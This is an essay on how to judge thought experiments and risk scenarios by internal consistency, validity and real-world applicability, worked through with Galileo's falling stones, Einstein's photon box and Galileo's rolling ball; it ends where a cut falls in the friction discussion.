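# Judging thought experiments and risk scenarios: internal consistency and real-world implications

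## Two questions to ask of an imagined case

In a thought experiment, someone imagines a situation and reasons about what would happen, in order to test or support a claim. Greek philosophers used thought experiments before Socrates, and physicists from Galileo to Einstein relied on them heavily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives an early example from the Roman poet Lucretius about whether space is infinite. Suppose the universe has an edge, and someone throws a spear at it. If the spear flies on, there is space beyond the supposed edge. If it bounces back, a wall must have stopped it, and the wall takes up space too. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge and is therefore infinite.

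A scenario argument starts from a description of future events and draws a conclusion about a real risk. The nuclear winter argument is an example. A nuclear war sets cities on fire, the smoke rises high enough to stay in the air for months, less sunlight reaches the ground, and harvests fail. A nuclear war could therefore starve people in countries that were not bombed.

The likelihood of the imagined events matters a great deal in a scenario argument but hardly at all in a thought experiment. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point when it contrasts thought experiments with the speculative futures that technology designers build. People who work with such futures sort them into possible, plausible, probable and preferable ones, whereas someone constructing a thought experiment picks any situation that has the relevant features.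 The fact that no spear-thrower will ever reach the edge of the universe doesn't refute Lucretius, but a proof that the smoke could never rise would refute the argument about nuclear winter.

Still, the same two questions apply to both. Does the stated result follow inside the imagined case? And is it true of anything outside?

### Internal and external validity

Experimenters ask these questions about ordinary experiments, and the American psychologist Donald Campbell gave them their usual names, internal and external validity, in 1957. Sartori (2023) summarises his distinction in *Putting the ‘Experiment’ back into the ‘Thought Experiment’*. An experiment has internal validity when the intervention caused the outcome, rather than a faulty instrument or an overlooked difference between the groups. External validity concerns which other settings, if any, the outcome carries over to.

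The drug benoxaprofen shows that a study's results can be sound for the people tested and still mislead about others. It was an anti-inflammatory for arthritis, sold in Britain from 1980 as Opren. According to Worrall (2007), in *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine*, it did very well in randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Those trials admitted only people between 18 and 65. But joint and muscle pain mostly afflicts the old, and when doctors gave them the drug, a significant number died of liver and kidney failure. *The Avoidable Scandal*, a history of the case, reports that over 500,000 people in Britain used the drug in two years, with over 60 reported deaths by the time it left the market in 1982. It also describes an early dosing study on 17 healthy men aged 21 to 55, whose bodies took 30 to 35 hours to clear half a dose. This slow clearance became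 the selling point, since patients would need only one dose a day. Even careful measurements of those men could not show how long an eighty-year-old would retain the drug.

In Sartori's version, the trial groups were a random sample of the whole population, and averaging the results hid the harm to older patients. This looks like a slip, because Worrall, whom he cites, reports the age limit, and *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) repeats it from the same source. With the age limit, the trials contained no evidence about patients over 65.

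Sartori's definitions, which build on Campbell's distinction, do not depend on this detail. An experimental setting S consists of a system X and its context (the initial and boundary conditions). A result R, reached by observing X or intervening on it, is internally valid if it correctly ascribes some property P to X in S. It is externally valid with respect to a target T if R is true of T. The target is the real system, or class of systems, that we want to learn about from the experiment. We have to name the target because a result can be true of forty-year-olds but not of their parents. Internal validity does not guarantee external validity. The definition of external validity does not require it either, because a botched experiment can by luck give a result that is true of the target.

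A thought experiment involves no observation, so its result must be correct for some other reason. Sartori takes an account of this from Kendall Walton, a philosopher of art who analysed paintings and novels as games of make-believe. A text makes some things true in the game by stating them, and rules of inference make further things true. Galileo, for instance, described a ball rolling down one side of a V-shaped track and up the other. He stipulated a perfectly round ball, hard smooth planes and no air resistance. These are idealisations, deliberate falsehoods that he meant to be harmless. Together with the mathematics of accelerated motion, they imply that the ball climbs to the height it started from, whatever the slope of the far side. If the far side is lowered until it lies flat, the ball can never regain its height, so it rolls for ever. Such a result is internally valid if the description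 states it or the rules yield it, and objecting that real balls stop does not show that it is invalid in this sense.

For Sartori, a thought experiment is externally valid if it accurately represents its target. No real ball rolls forever, so Galileo's result must be translated before it is true of real balls, for example into a claim about what a body would do if no force acted on it.

A critic can challenge a thought experiment on either question. Newton imagined two spheres joined by a cord, turning about their common centre in an otherwise empty universe, and argued that only motion relative to absolute space could explain the tension in the cord. The nineteenth-century physicist Ernst Mach objected that nothing observable in such a universe distinguishes turning spheres from spheres at rest, so Newton had no grounds for assuming the tension. Sartori classes this as a dispute about internal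 validity, because it concerns what is true in the imagined universe. A critic who accepts the tension can still ask whether Newton's conclusion applies to our universe.

### Consistency, validity, soundness, plausibility, probability

People often use several other terms of praise for an imagined case interchangeably, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A town of 1,000 people gets all its water from one tank, which holds 30,000 litres. Each person uses 10 litres a day. The pipe that fills the tank breaks, and nobody repairs it or brings in water, so the town runs dry after three days. Someone might offer this as an argument about a real town that actually has two such tanks and 2,000 inhabitants.

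| Notion | Question | Verdict on the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal consistency | Can all the assumptions hold together? | Yes |
| Internal validity | Does the result follow from them? | Yes: 30,000 litres at 10,000 a day last three days |
| Soundness | Does the result follow, and are the assumptions true of the real town? | No: the author has the wrong number of tanks and of people |
| Plausibility | Does the course of events deserve to be taken seriously? | Yes, if such pipes do break and repairs are sometimes slow |
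| Probability | How likely is it, as a number, over a stated period? | Unknown: the case contains nothing to calculate it from |

(Ajmani and colleagues use "soundness" for the truth of the premises alone. Logicians usually want a valid argument as well, and the table follows them.)

Soundness is also different from external validity. The real town has 60,000 litres and uses 20,000 a day, so it too runs dry after three days. The argument is unsound, but its conclusion is true of the real town because two errors happen to cancel. A physicist who ignores friction also reasons from a false premise, but has reasons to think it won't make the conclusion false.

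Small changes to the case also show that consistency and internal validity don't guarantee each other. If the conclusion were that the mayor resigns on the fourth day, the assumptions would still be consistent, but the conclusion would no longer follow from them. If we instead added the assumption that the tank gets fresh water every night, the tank would both receive water and receive none. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that the town runs dry and that it never does. Internal validity is useless in such a case, so we have to check consistency first.

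Passing both checks does little to make a case plausible. If the broken pipe were replaced with two hundred elephants that drink 150 litres each, the tank would be empty in a day. The assumptions are consistent and the arithmetic is correct, but no water engineer would spend time on this case. The broken pipe does belong in the town's emergency plan, and the engineer can include it without estimating its probability. To estimate that, she would need records of breakages and repair times, which more arithmetic about the tank can't provide.

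### Working through a "what if"

In *Thought Experiments* (2005), the philosopher Rachel Cooper describes how people establish consistency in practice. In her view, thought experimenters ask "what if" questions and adjust their picture of the world to fit the answers. They use explicit laws where they have them and otherwise rely on tacit knowledge and on what their words mean. Rigour separates this from daydreaming. Someone who imagines being Prime Minister and decreeing longer university vacations must also shorten the courses or lengthen the degrees, and then find the money. Only the relevant consequences count, though. When Einstein imagined running alongside a beam of light, he didn't need to consider what would happen to his shoes.

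If the thinker arrives at an internally consistent model, she may conclude that the situation is possible. If she finds that no consistent model can be had, usually because she has run into a contradiction, she concludes that it is impossible. Whether this is physical or merely logical possibility depends on whether she kept the actual laws of nature fixed. Cooper acknowledges that many philosophers distrust the step from "I can imagine it" to "it is possible". She answers that the thinker does more than picture the scene, because the thinker builds it out of laws and concepts that already imply things about what can happen. That seems right, but it makes the verdict only as reliable as those laws and concepts.

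If an imagined situation is impossible, we also know that the actual world is not like that, but if it is possible, we still don't know whether the world is like that.

Cooper expects thought experiments to fail in two ways. Sometimes nobody can answer the "what if" question. Bernard Williams asked what we should say if people split like amoebas, and Cooper replies that we cannot work out how this would happen. If people split down the middle, each half has one leg and falls over. If they split into two complete people, they must first grow a spare head and limbs. At other times the thinker misjudges what is consistent. Her example is a version of Lucretius's spear. Lucretius assumes that a finite universe must have an edge, but something can be finite and have no edge, as the surface of a sphere does.

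### When the contradiction is the point

A reductio refutes a set of claims by deriving a contradiction from them. The usual example is Galileo's falling stones, where Aristotle's rule implies that two stones tied together would fall both faster and slower than the heavier stone alone. An inconsistency of this kind counts as success, provided two conditions hold. The set-up must be admissible, meaning that a defender of the theory under test has no good reason to refuse to consider it, and the contradiction must come from the theory rather than from something the storyteller added.

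Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, uses a puzzle about special relativity to show that the latter condition is easy to violate without noticing. A long rod cut from a flat metal plate exactly fits the slot it left. Far out in space, the rod drifts at an angle towards the plate while staying parallel to the slot. In relativity, moving bodies contract in the direction of their motion. An observer on the plate therefore finds the rod shorter than the slot, so it passes through easily. An observer on the rod finds the plate moving and the slot contracted, so the rod is too long to pass. These two conclusions contradict each other. One tempting way out is to deny that the contraction is real, since the observers would agree if lengths never changed with motion.

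Norton writes out the reasoning premise by premise and finds the problem elsewhere. The contradiction does follow from the story's premises, but the storyteller added one that relativity denies, namely that the two views are the same except that rod and slot have traded places. In relativity, a change of viewpoint also rotates bodies that lie obliquely to the motion. For the observer on the rod, rod and slot are therefore no longer parallel, and the longer rod passes through the shorter slot at a tilt, so both observers agree that it passes.

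A contradiction shows that a set of claims can't all be true, but not which of them to reject. A resolution, which proposes what to give up or change, therefore needs its own defence. Norton concedes that what a scientist takes a reductio to refute depends largely on how she set up the argument and on her wider interests.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The puzzle belongs to a longer argument about how people can learn about nature just by thinking. Norton holds that thought experiments are ordinary arguments with picturesque details, so whatever they teach about the world was already in their stated or tacit premises, and deduction or induction only transforms it. He claims that one can always reconstruct a scientific thought experiment as an argument, and that performing it consists of carrying out that argument. He also reasons that because people use thought experiments with confidence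 even though some err, a good one must have a recognisable form, of the kind logic studies, that makes its result reliable whatever the details (Newton's bucket may be wood or leather). Cooper objects that an argument that reaches the same conclusion need not be what went on in the thinker's head, and that imagining a shade of blue one has never seen does not look like inference from premises. These objections weaken Norton's claim about performance much more than his advice about where to look when a thought experiment goes wrong.

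James Robert Brown, his long-standing opponent, agrees that some thought experiments are just arguments but thinks that a few do more. In these, he holds, the mind perceives laws of nature directly, much as Platonists about mathematics think that it perceives numbers, and so gains knowledge that neither observation nor logic supplied. The claim rests on his division of thought experiments into destructive and constructive ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A destructive case may

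- draw a contradiction out of a theory, as Galileo's stones do;
- bring a theory into conflict with other firm beliefs, as with Schrödinger's cat, where quantum theory on one reading leaves a cat in a mixture of alive and dead;
- undermine a premise, as when Judith Thomson's story of a violinist who needs the use of your body for nine months separates a right to life from a right to whatever sustains it;
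- counter another thought experiment by disputing what would happen in it, as Mach did with Newton.

Constructive cases support a theory. Some only illustrate it, as when Newton imagined a cannon firing a ball farther and farther until it circled the earth as the moon does. Others argue for something new. Einstein imagined a beam of light crossing an accelerating lift and concluded that gravity bends light. Maxwell's demon, a tiny doorkeeper who sorts fast molecules from slow ones, also counts as constructive.

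Brown's special few thought experiments refute one theory and establish its successor at the same time. Norton points out that the rod and slot case appears to do this too. It seems to refute relativistic contraction and establish that lengths don't change, but that conclusion is false. Brown replies that eyesight is sometimes wrong too, and people still rely on it. But people know a fair amount about how eyesight works and when to distrust it, and there is no comparable account of how they perceive laws of nature. To explain what went wrong with the rod, Brown would have to point to the false assumption about symmetry, which is already Norton's diagnosis.

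## Thought experiments that expose a contradiction

### Galileo's tied stones

Galileo (1638), in *Two New Sciences*, presented his case of the falling stones as a conversation. Salviati speaks for Galileo, Simplicio defends Aristotle, and Sagredo is an intelligent outsider. According to Simplicio, Aristotle held that bodies falling through the same medium have speeds in proportion to their weights, so a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Sagredo answers that he has made the test. If a cannon ball of a hundred pounds or more and a half-pound musket ball fall from 200 cubits (roughly 100 metres), the cannon ball lands less than a hand's span ahead. Salviati thinks that a short argument is enough to refute Aristotle without any experiment:

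1. Every falling body has a natural speed in a given medium, and only some force or resistance can change it.
2. When a fast body and a slow one fall joined together, the slow one holds back the fast one and the fast one hurries the slow one along.
3. A large stone falls with a speed of 8 and a small stone with a speed of 4.
4. Tied together, they therefore fall with a speed below 8.
5. But the tied stones weigh more than the large stone alone.
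6. By Aristotle's rule, they therefore fall with a speed above 8.

Salviati doesn't say how far above 8 the pair's speed should be, but we can calculate it from the rule. If speed is proportional to weight, the large stone weighs twice as much as the small one. The pair then weighs one and a half times as much as the large stone and should fall with a speed of 12. An Aristotelian who claims only that heavier bodies fall faster can't calculate an exact speed but runs into the same contradiction.

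*Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (Gendler, 1998) traces the contradiction in Galileo's thought experiment to three claims, which *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* (El Skaf, 2018) repeats. The claims are that speed is mediative (the speed of a combined body lies between the speeds of its parts), that weight is additive, and that speed is proportional to weight. They can't all be true, because a combined body weighs more than either part, so it should fall faster than both, but the first claim puts its speed between theirs.

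Simplicio can't see how adding weight could slow a stone down. Salviati replies that the small stone adds no weight to the large one while they fall. A handful of hemp on a stone in a balance raises the reading by several ounces, but when the two are tied together and dropped, the hemp doesn't press on the stone. We feel a load on our shoulders only while we hold it up. If we fell as fast as the load, it couldn't press on us, just as we couldn't spear a man who runs away as fast as we chase him.

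This reply creates a bigger problem for Salviati than he admits. If the small stone adds no weight during the fall, the fifth step, which the contradiction depends on, is false of falling stones. An Aristotelian could then say that the tied pair isn't heavier in the sense that matters for falling. But then the weight in his rule is no longer the weight that a balance measures, and he has to explain what it is and how to find it.

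### Ways out for the Aristotelian

He could also deny that the tied stones are one body. Aristotle's rule gives a speed for each body, so if the tied stones are still two bodies, it gives speeds of 8 and 4 but none for the pair. Strohminger (2021), in *Two ways of imagining Galileo's experiment*, observes that on the standard interpretation the principle under attack relies on an extremely liberal notion of what a body is. *Parts of Falling Objects* (2022) bears on the same point because its formal reconstruction, which uses the logic of parts and wholes, relies on a principle that Galileo never states.

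If the Aristotelian takes this route, he has to say when two stones become one. Suppose we replace the string with a thick rope, then with glue, then with cement. At some point the pair becomes a single body, and its speed must jump to 12 from below 8. The rule doesn't specify that point, and it is hard to believe that a little more glue could make a falling stone speed up so much. Few people would want to hold this position, though the problem doesn't make it inconsistent.

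A more serious objection is that air slows small bodies more than large ones of the same shape and material, because small bodies have more surface for their weight. The result then depends on how we join the two bodies, as El Skaf explains with an example from the philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg. Two lead balls tied side by side reach a final speed between their separate final speeds, but if we melt them into one ball, it falls faster than either.

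Some invented numbers make the difference visible. Let one ball have twice the radius of the other, so that it has four times the surface and eight times the weight. Suppose that drag is proportional to surface and to speed, and ignore any effect that one ball has on the air around the other. A ball stops accelerating when drag balances weight, so its final speed is its weight divided by its surface:

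| Falling body | Weight | Surface | Final speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large ball | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Both, tied | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Both, melted into one | 9 | 4.33 | 2.08 |

For the melted ball, the premise that the combination falls at an in-between speed is false, so the contradiction with "heavier bodies fall faster" disappears. Aristotle's strict proportion is still wrong on these numbers, since the large ball weighs eight times as much as the small one but falls only twice as fast. However, showing this requires the physics of drag.

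Galileo could not avoid the problem by setting the case in a vacuum, because his opponents thought a vacuum impossible and could have refused to consider it. Instead he chose bodies on which air has very little effect. Salviati admits that the larger ball arrives two finger-breadths ahead, and tells Simplicio not to hide Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits behind those two fingers. Later in the dialogue he explains the small difference by the roughness of surfaces, which catch the air. El Skaf rightly thinks that this explanation entitles Galileo to ignore the effect when he ties the stones together, but it also makes the famous passage depend on physics that comes many pages later.

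### Why equal fall does not follow

Philosophers often credit the tied stones with much more than a refutation. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown (2004) argues that the case first refutes Aristotle's theory and then makes it obvious that the right theory is that a heavy body, a light body and the two combined all fall at the same speed. It is his main example of the few thought experiments he thinks go beyond argument. In *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, Schrenk (2004) doubts that the case either refutes Aristotle or establishes the new law.

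The doubt about the new law is easy to justify, because Galileo himself once combined the tied stones with a different law. El Skaf found the same thought experiment in *De Motu*, a manuscript that Galileo wrote around 1590 and never published. There Galileo held that a body's speed depends on its specific weight (its weight for a given volume) minus the specific weight of the medium. In one of his examples, two bodies of equal size weigh 8 and 6, and the same volume of the medium weighs 4, so their speeds are 4 and 2. In a vacuum, where nothing is subtracted, their speeds would be 8 and 6, so on this theory lead falls faster than wood even without air.

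The tied-stones argument does not refute this theory. If we join those two bodies, the combination has an average specific weight of 7, so it falls at 3 in the medium and at 7 in the vacuum. Both speeds lie between those of the parts, as they should. Specific weight, like speed, is mediative, and the contradiction arose only because absolute weight is additive.

To conclude from the tied stones that bodies fall equally, we also need to assume that a body's speed depends only on its weight, as El Skaf reports from Norton's reconstruction of the argument. The result then follows for ordinary cases. Two equal stones fall at the same speed, and the pair's speed must lie between theirs, so the pair falls at that speed too, although it weighs twice as much as either stone. The same argument works when we add a third equal stone, and so on up to a thousand. So if only weight matters, multiplying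 it doesn't change the speed. But Galileo gave different answers at different times of his life about whether only weight matters.

In *Two New Sciences*, Galileo concludes only that large and small bodies of the same specific gravity fall equally fast. For bodies of different materials, he turns to observation. In mercury, gold sinks while other metals and stones float. In air, a ball of gold falling 100 cubits would beat one of copper by less than four fingers. Because differences in speed shrink as the medium gets thinner, Salviati finds it highly probable that they would vanish in a vacuum. He is right to say only "highly probable", because the theory of 1590 also implies that differences shrink in thinner media, except that they level off above zero.

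Galileo needed another argument to choose between the two theories. Over a fall of a few cubits, lead hardly gains on an inflated bladder, but over a long fall it leaves the bladder far behind. Galileo reasoned that the specific weights, which stay the same throughout the fall, would produce a constant ratio of distances. Because the ratio grows, he attributed the difference to air resistance, which increases as a body speeds up. El Skaf concludes that in both 1590 and 1638 the thought experiment served only to eliminate absolute weight as a cause of differences in speed.

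### Häggqvist's schema

In 2009 the philosopher Sören Häggqvist proposed a general form for thought experiments that test a theory. El Skaf (2021), in *Probing theoretical statements with thought experiments*, discusses it as a close relative of his own account. The form uses three letters. C is the imagined situation, T is the theory under test, and W is a statement about what happens in C. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

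1. C is possible (◇C).
2. If T holds, then W would be true in C (T → (C □→ W)).
3. W would be false in C (C □→ ¬W).
4. So T is false (¬T).

The diamond means "it is possible that", the plain arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The arrow with a box means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". In the example of the stones, C is that someone drops the two tied stones, T is Aristotle's rule, and W is that the pair falls faster than the large stone alone. The rule implies that W would be true if C were. But the slow stone would hold back the fast one, making W false, so the rule is false.

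The argument fails without the premise that C is possible. On the usual logic of counterfactuals, anything would be the case if something impossible happened. So if C were impossible, "W would be true" and "W would be false" could both hold without counting against T. This is why Galileo's opponents could have dismissed a case set in a vacuum.

The schema also shows which premises a critic can reject. She can deny that C is possible, that the theory implies W, or that W would be false. The last option is often the most interesting, since the third premise relies on the thinker's judgement about what would happen. The schema is also demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is surprising that none of the commonly accepted philosophical thought experiments satisfies Häggqvist's model.

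One drawback of the schema is that it goes straight to "T is false". In the stones example, the third premise relies on a claim about how joined bodies fall, and someone who trusts Aristotle more than that claim can keep his theory and reject the claim.

### Six steps from question to resolution

El Skaf separates these stages. He divides a thought experiment that reveals and resolves an inconsistency into six steps, which apply to the stones as follows:

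1. **Target question.** Does a body's weight determine how fast it falls?
2. **Scenario.** This contains theoretical statements (Aristotle's rule, and the claim that joined bodies fall at an in-between speed), an experimental arrangement (two stones and a string), and idealisations (the slight difference in air resistance doesn't count). It may also contain parts that no theory describes, whose behaviour the author just stipulates, as Maxwell did with his demon.
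3. **Unfolding.** The thinker applies the statements to the arrangement and traces what happens.
4. **Output.** The unfolding yields a proposition: the tied pair falls more slowly than the large stone.
5. **Inconsistency.** A further piece of argument interprets the output. The pair is heavier than the large stone, so the output conflicts with Aristotle's rule.
6. **Resolution.** The author proposes what to change: weight does not make bodies of the same material fall at different speeds.

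For El Skaf, it doesn't matter whether someone performs the third step by working through sentences or by picturing the stones. A reader who needs to write out every premise should get the same result as one who sees it at once, and a derivation can settle any disagreement.

The output follows from the scenario if the thinker has worked through it correctly, but the sixth step, the resolution, is only a conjecture. Galileo's two theories show that more than one resolution is possible even after everyone agrees to drop Aristotle's rule. A box that Einstein described in 1930 is a better example, because he and others used it to reach several different conclusions.

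### Einstein's photon box

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how exactly certain pairs of quantities can be known together, such as a particle's position and momentum, or the energy of a process and its time. The product of the uncertainty in energy, ΔE, and the uncertainty in time, Δt, can't be much smaller than Planck's constant h, a tiny fixed number. At the 1930 Solvay conference, a meeting of leading physicists, Einstein described a device that seemed to beat this limit. The account comes from the physicist Niels Bohr's 1949 recollections, which El Skaf follows.

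A box full of light has a hole in its side, and a clock inside the box controls a shutter over the hole. The clock opens the shutter for a very short time, and a single photon, or particle of light, escapes. An experimenter weighs the box before and after. The clock gives the time of escape. The photon carries off the energy that the box loses, so the box's loss of mass, m, gives the photon's energy by Einstein's equation E = mc², where c is the speed of light. Nothing seems to limit the accuracy of either measurement, so the experimenter could know both the time and the energy as exactly as she liked.

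Bohr answered the next day. He hung the box from a spring balance, gave it a pointer and a scale, and asked what weighing it would involve. His reasoning goes like this:

1. **Position.** The experimenter reads the pointer with some uncertainty Δq, so the height of the box is uncertain by Δq.
2. **Momentum.** By the uncertainty principle for position and momentum, the momentum of the box is then uncertain by at least about Δp = h/Δq.
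3. **Weighing time.** Suppose that she wants to find the mass to within Δm. In a weighing that lasts a time τ, gravity gives an extra mass Δm an extra momentum of gτΔm, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The uncertainty Δp will hide this effect unless gτΔm is larger than h/Δq. So τ must be larger than h/(gΔmΔq).
4. **Clock.** According to general relativity, Einstein's own theory of gravity, a clock runs at a different rate when it is higher or lower. A height difference of Δq changes the rate by the fraction gΔq/c². Over the weighing, the clock's reading therefore becomes uncertain by Δt = τgΔq/c².
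5. **Result.** Putting the minimum weighing time into the last formula makes g and Δq cancel, which leaves Δt > h/(Δm c²). Since ΔE = Δm c², it follows that ΔE × Δt > h.

The reply works because of this cancellation. Suppose the experimenter wants to detect the mass of one photon of green light, about 4 × 10⁻³⁶ kilograms, and reads the pointer to within a millimetre. The weighing must last nearly five hours, and during that time the clock's reading becomes uncertain by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. If she reads the pointer ten times more finely, each second of weighing adds a tenth as much uncertainty to the clock's reading, but the weighing takes ten times longer, so the total uncertainty in the time is unchanged.

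In Bohr's account, Einstein tried to show that quantum mechanics contradicts itself and failed because he hadn't taken his own theory into account. The historian Don Howard disputed this in 1990. El Skaf reports that Howard cites a letter the physicist Paul Ehrenfest sent to Bohr in July 1931, less than a year after the conference. Ehrenfest wrote that Einstein had told him he no longer doubted the uncertainty relations at all and had invented the box for a totally different purpose.

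Howard argues that Einstein's purpose was to show that quantum mechanics is incomplete, meaning it leaves out something real. In this version, the photon is already far away when the experimenter decides what to measure on the box. She can find out either exactly when the photon will arrive somewhere or exactly how much energy it has. Einstein could not believe that her choice instantly changes a distant photon, so he inferred that the photon had a definite position and energy all along, which the quantum description does not give. He later developed this idea with two colleagues in the EPR argument of 1935. Bohr's calculation about the clock doesn't answer this argument, because the argument doesn't require measuring both quantities.

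The box appeared a third time in a two-page paper of 1931 by Einstein, Richard Tolman and Boris Podolsky. In this version, two particles leave the box at the same moment. One flies straight to an observer, and the other takes a long detour via a mirror. The observer measures the first particle's momentum and then its arrival time, and from these works out when the shutter opened. Weighing the box gives the total energy that left it, and subtracting the first particle's energy gives the second's. She can then predict both the energy and the arrival time of the second particle before it reaches her. Her clock is so far from the box that the weighing can't disturb it, which rules out Bohr's reply.

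This output contradicts the uncertainty principle as directly as the one that Bohr attributed to Einstein the year before. Yet the three physicists kept the principle and concluded that nobody can reconstruct the first particle's past motion in the way described, so the principle must also limit what we can know about the past. El Skaf points out that they could just as well have used the case to attack the principle. Their choice depended on how much they trusted the principle, and that trust did not come from the thought experiment.

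### Contradictions in principle and in application

Bohr's reply also annoyed the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought it illegitimate to save one theory by bringing in another. Einstein had analyzed the weighing using Newton's theory of gravity. Popper argued that if quantum mechanics escapes Einstein's objection only when we replace Newton's theory with general relativity, then quantum mechanics must contradict Newton's theory, and we could even derive parts of general relativity from quantum mechanics. He found both conclusions absurd.

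In 1973 Sheldon Krimsky replied that Popper had conflated two kinds of inconsistency. In internal inconsistency, the principles of two theories contradict each other by logic alone. In external inconsistency, the principles are compatible, and a contradiction appears only when someone applies them to a particular experimental arrangement. These terms are unrelated to internal and external validity, so "contradiction in principle" and "contradiction in application" are clearer names. Quantum mechanics and Newton's theory of gravity have a contradiction in application for a box with a clock inside, weighed on a spring balance. This contradiction isn't absurd, and it doesn't allow anyone to derive general relativity from quantum mechanics.

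El Skaf illustrates the difference with Bohr's early theory of the atom, which physicists used before quantum mechanics. One of its rules allowed an atom only certain separate energies, while classical electrodynamics allowed a continuous range. Those two statements contradict each other directly. In 1926 Wolfgang Pauli found a conflict of the other kind. He imagined a hydrogen atom in an electric and a magnetic field pointing the same way, and then imagined slowly turning the fields in opposite directions. The rules for slow changes allowed the atom to end up in a state with the magnetic quantum number 0, which the theory forbade. The philosopher Peter Vickers says there are hundreds of ways to apply such fields without a contradiction, and that Pauli's may be the only one that produces it. Pauli called for a radical change in the foundations. Physicists didn't have to work out which rule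 to drop, because the new quantum mechanics was already replacing the whole theory.

Krimsky's distinction matters for Norton's view that thought experiments are arguments. In 1991 Norton added what he calls the elimination thesis. He holds that thought experiments contain particulars irrelevant to their general conclusions, and that an argument without those particulars can establish the same conclusion as a good thought experiment. His example is Einstein's story of a physicist who is drugged and wakes up in a closed box, unable to tell acceleration from gravity. Neither the drug nor the person's profession is relevant to the conclusion.

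El Skaf accepts a modest reading of the thesis, which says that we can delete or change some details and that the conclusion will not mention them. But El Skaf rejects the strong reading, which says that we can delete the whole experimental set-up and derive the conclusion from general principles. If we could always do that, every contradiction in application would really be a contradiction in principle. For the photon box, we would need a theory that unites quantum mechanics and general relativity, and could then show that its principles contradict Newton's. Nobody has such a theory. One may exist some day, but Norton gives no argument that we can always turn a contradiction in application into a contradiction in principle.

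In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton himself seems to need only the modest reading. The philosopher Michael Bishop had objected that a thought experiment can't be an argument, because Einstein and Bohr discussed one thought experiment but gave two arguments. Norton replies, in a passage El Skaf quotes, that there were two similar thought experiments and two similar arguments. The arguments share their experimental premises but differ in their premises about space and time. If the arguments have experimental premises, they still include the set-up.

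A defender of the strong reading could try to restate the premise in general terms, so that it is about any body that hangs from a spring and carries a clock, instead of "this box". That removes the individual box but keeps the spring, the clock and the weighing, which the contradiction depends on. Whether this counts as eliminating the particulars depends partly on what "particulars" means, and Norton admits that he has not specified this closely. What counts against the strong reading is that an argument can depend on some details of its set-up, and one finds out which by trying to do without them. Galileo's stones can be yellow or blue, and weigh 12 and 6 instead of 8 and 4. But they must be of the same material and shape, or their weight is no longer the only difference between them.

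None of this shows that thought experiments are more than arguments. Bohr's reply is entirely an argument, even though it has premises about a spring balance. Gendler does think thought experiments are more than arguments, which is a much stronger claim than El Skaf's. She uses Galileo's stones to support the view that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information could not.

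### Five strategies for a critic

If a thought experiment can go wrong, we need some reason to trust one that seems to go right. El Skaf finds it where experimenters find theirs, in repetition: other people work through the same scenario and see whether they get the same output. He collects five strategies that critics have used when they did not, or when they did and still disagreed with the author:

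- **Replace the theoretical statements.** Bohr traced the weighing of the box with general relativity instead of Newton's theory of gravity.
- **Refuse to leave part of the set-up undescribed.** Later physicists replaced Maxwell's demon with a mechanical trapdoor and asked whether it could do the demon's work.
- **Show that the author misapplied the theory.** In 1911 Paul Langevin applied special relativity correctly to a pair of twins and found that only the one who travels comes back younger, so the theory does not contradict itself.
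- **Reject an idealisation.** An Aristotelian can refuse to ignore the resistance of the air when Galileo's stones fall.
- **Accept the inconsistency and resolve it differently.** Einstein concluded that quantum mechanics is incomplete, but most physicists preferred to give up his assumptions about distant objects.

Critics who use the first four strategies attack the output, claiming that the contradiction doesn't arise or that it arises from something the author should not have assumed. The puzzle of the rod and the slot belongs with Langevin's twins, since Norton removed the contradiction by applying relativity correctly. Bohr's reply could also appear under the second strategy if we think Einstein had left the weighing undescribed, so the list is better as a set of things to try than as a classification. El Skaf thinks that when all four fail, scientists should agree that the statements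 in the scenario conflict, and sometimes they do agree. Even then, critics can still use the fifth strategy.

Häggqvist is less hopeful about repeating thought experiments. If someone questions what an ordinary experiment showed, we can invite her to look for herself. If she questions what would happen in an imagined case, we can only tell her to think again, which is much less convincing. El Skaf answers that in physics we can tell her more, because we can write down which theoretical statements we used and where. The photon box gives both views some support. The set-up was definite enough for Bohr to find a disputed step overnight and calculate its effect, but some seventy years later physicists were still publishing new versions of the box to find out whether and how the uncertainty principle holds in it.

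## Carrying a result from the imagined case to the world

### A ball with and without friction

People can agree about what happens in an imagined case and still be wrong about the world. Nobody disputes the physics of Galileo's imagined V-shaped channel. Galileo derived the law of equal heights, by which the ball climbs back to its starting height, from a long series of theorems about uniformly accelerated motion. A physicist today would derive it from the conservation of energy. The ball gains speed as it rolls down and loses speed as it climbs, and if it loses no energy, it can't stop lower than it started.

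Lowering the far slope leads to the idea of inertia. A ball released from a height of one metre rolls 1.4 metres up a 45-degree slope before it stops, 5.8 metres up a 10-degree slope, and 57 metres up a 1-degree slope. On a level track it never stops, which contradicted the older belief that a moving body comes to rest once the cause of its motion stops acting.

Sartori finds an idealisation that Galileo never mentions, in addition to the round ball, the smooth planes and the missing air. Galileo analysed accelerated motion only along straight lines, so he had to treat the corner at the bottom as if it were a smooth curve. But if both sides slope at 45 degrees, they meet at a right angle, and a real ball would run straight into the far side.

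Friction affects the two laws very differently. Suppose that the near side slopes at 45 degrees, and that for every metre the ball travels horizontally, friction takes one centimetre off the height it can still reach. A ball released from one metre then behaves as follows:

| Slope of the far side | Distance travelled up it without friction | Distance with friction | Height reached with friction |
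| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45° | 1.41 m | 1.39 m | 98 cm |
| 10° | 5.76 m | 5.40 m | 94 cm |
| 1° | 57.3 m | 36.1 m | 63 cm |
| Level | Never stops | 99 m | 0 cm |

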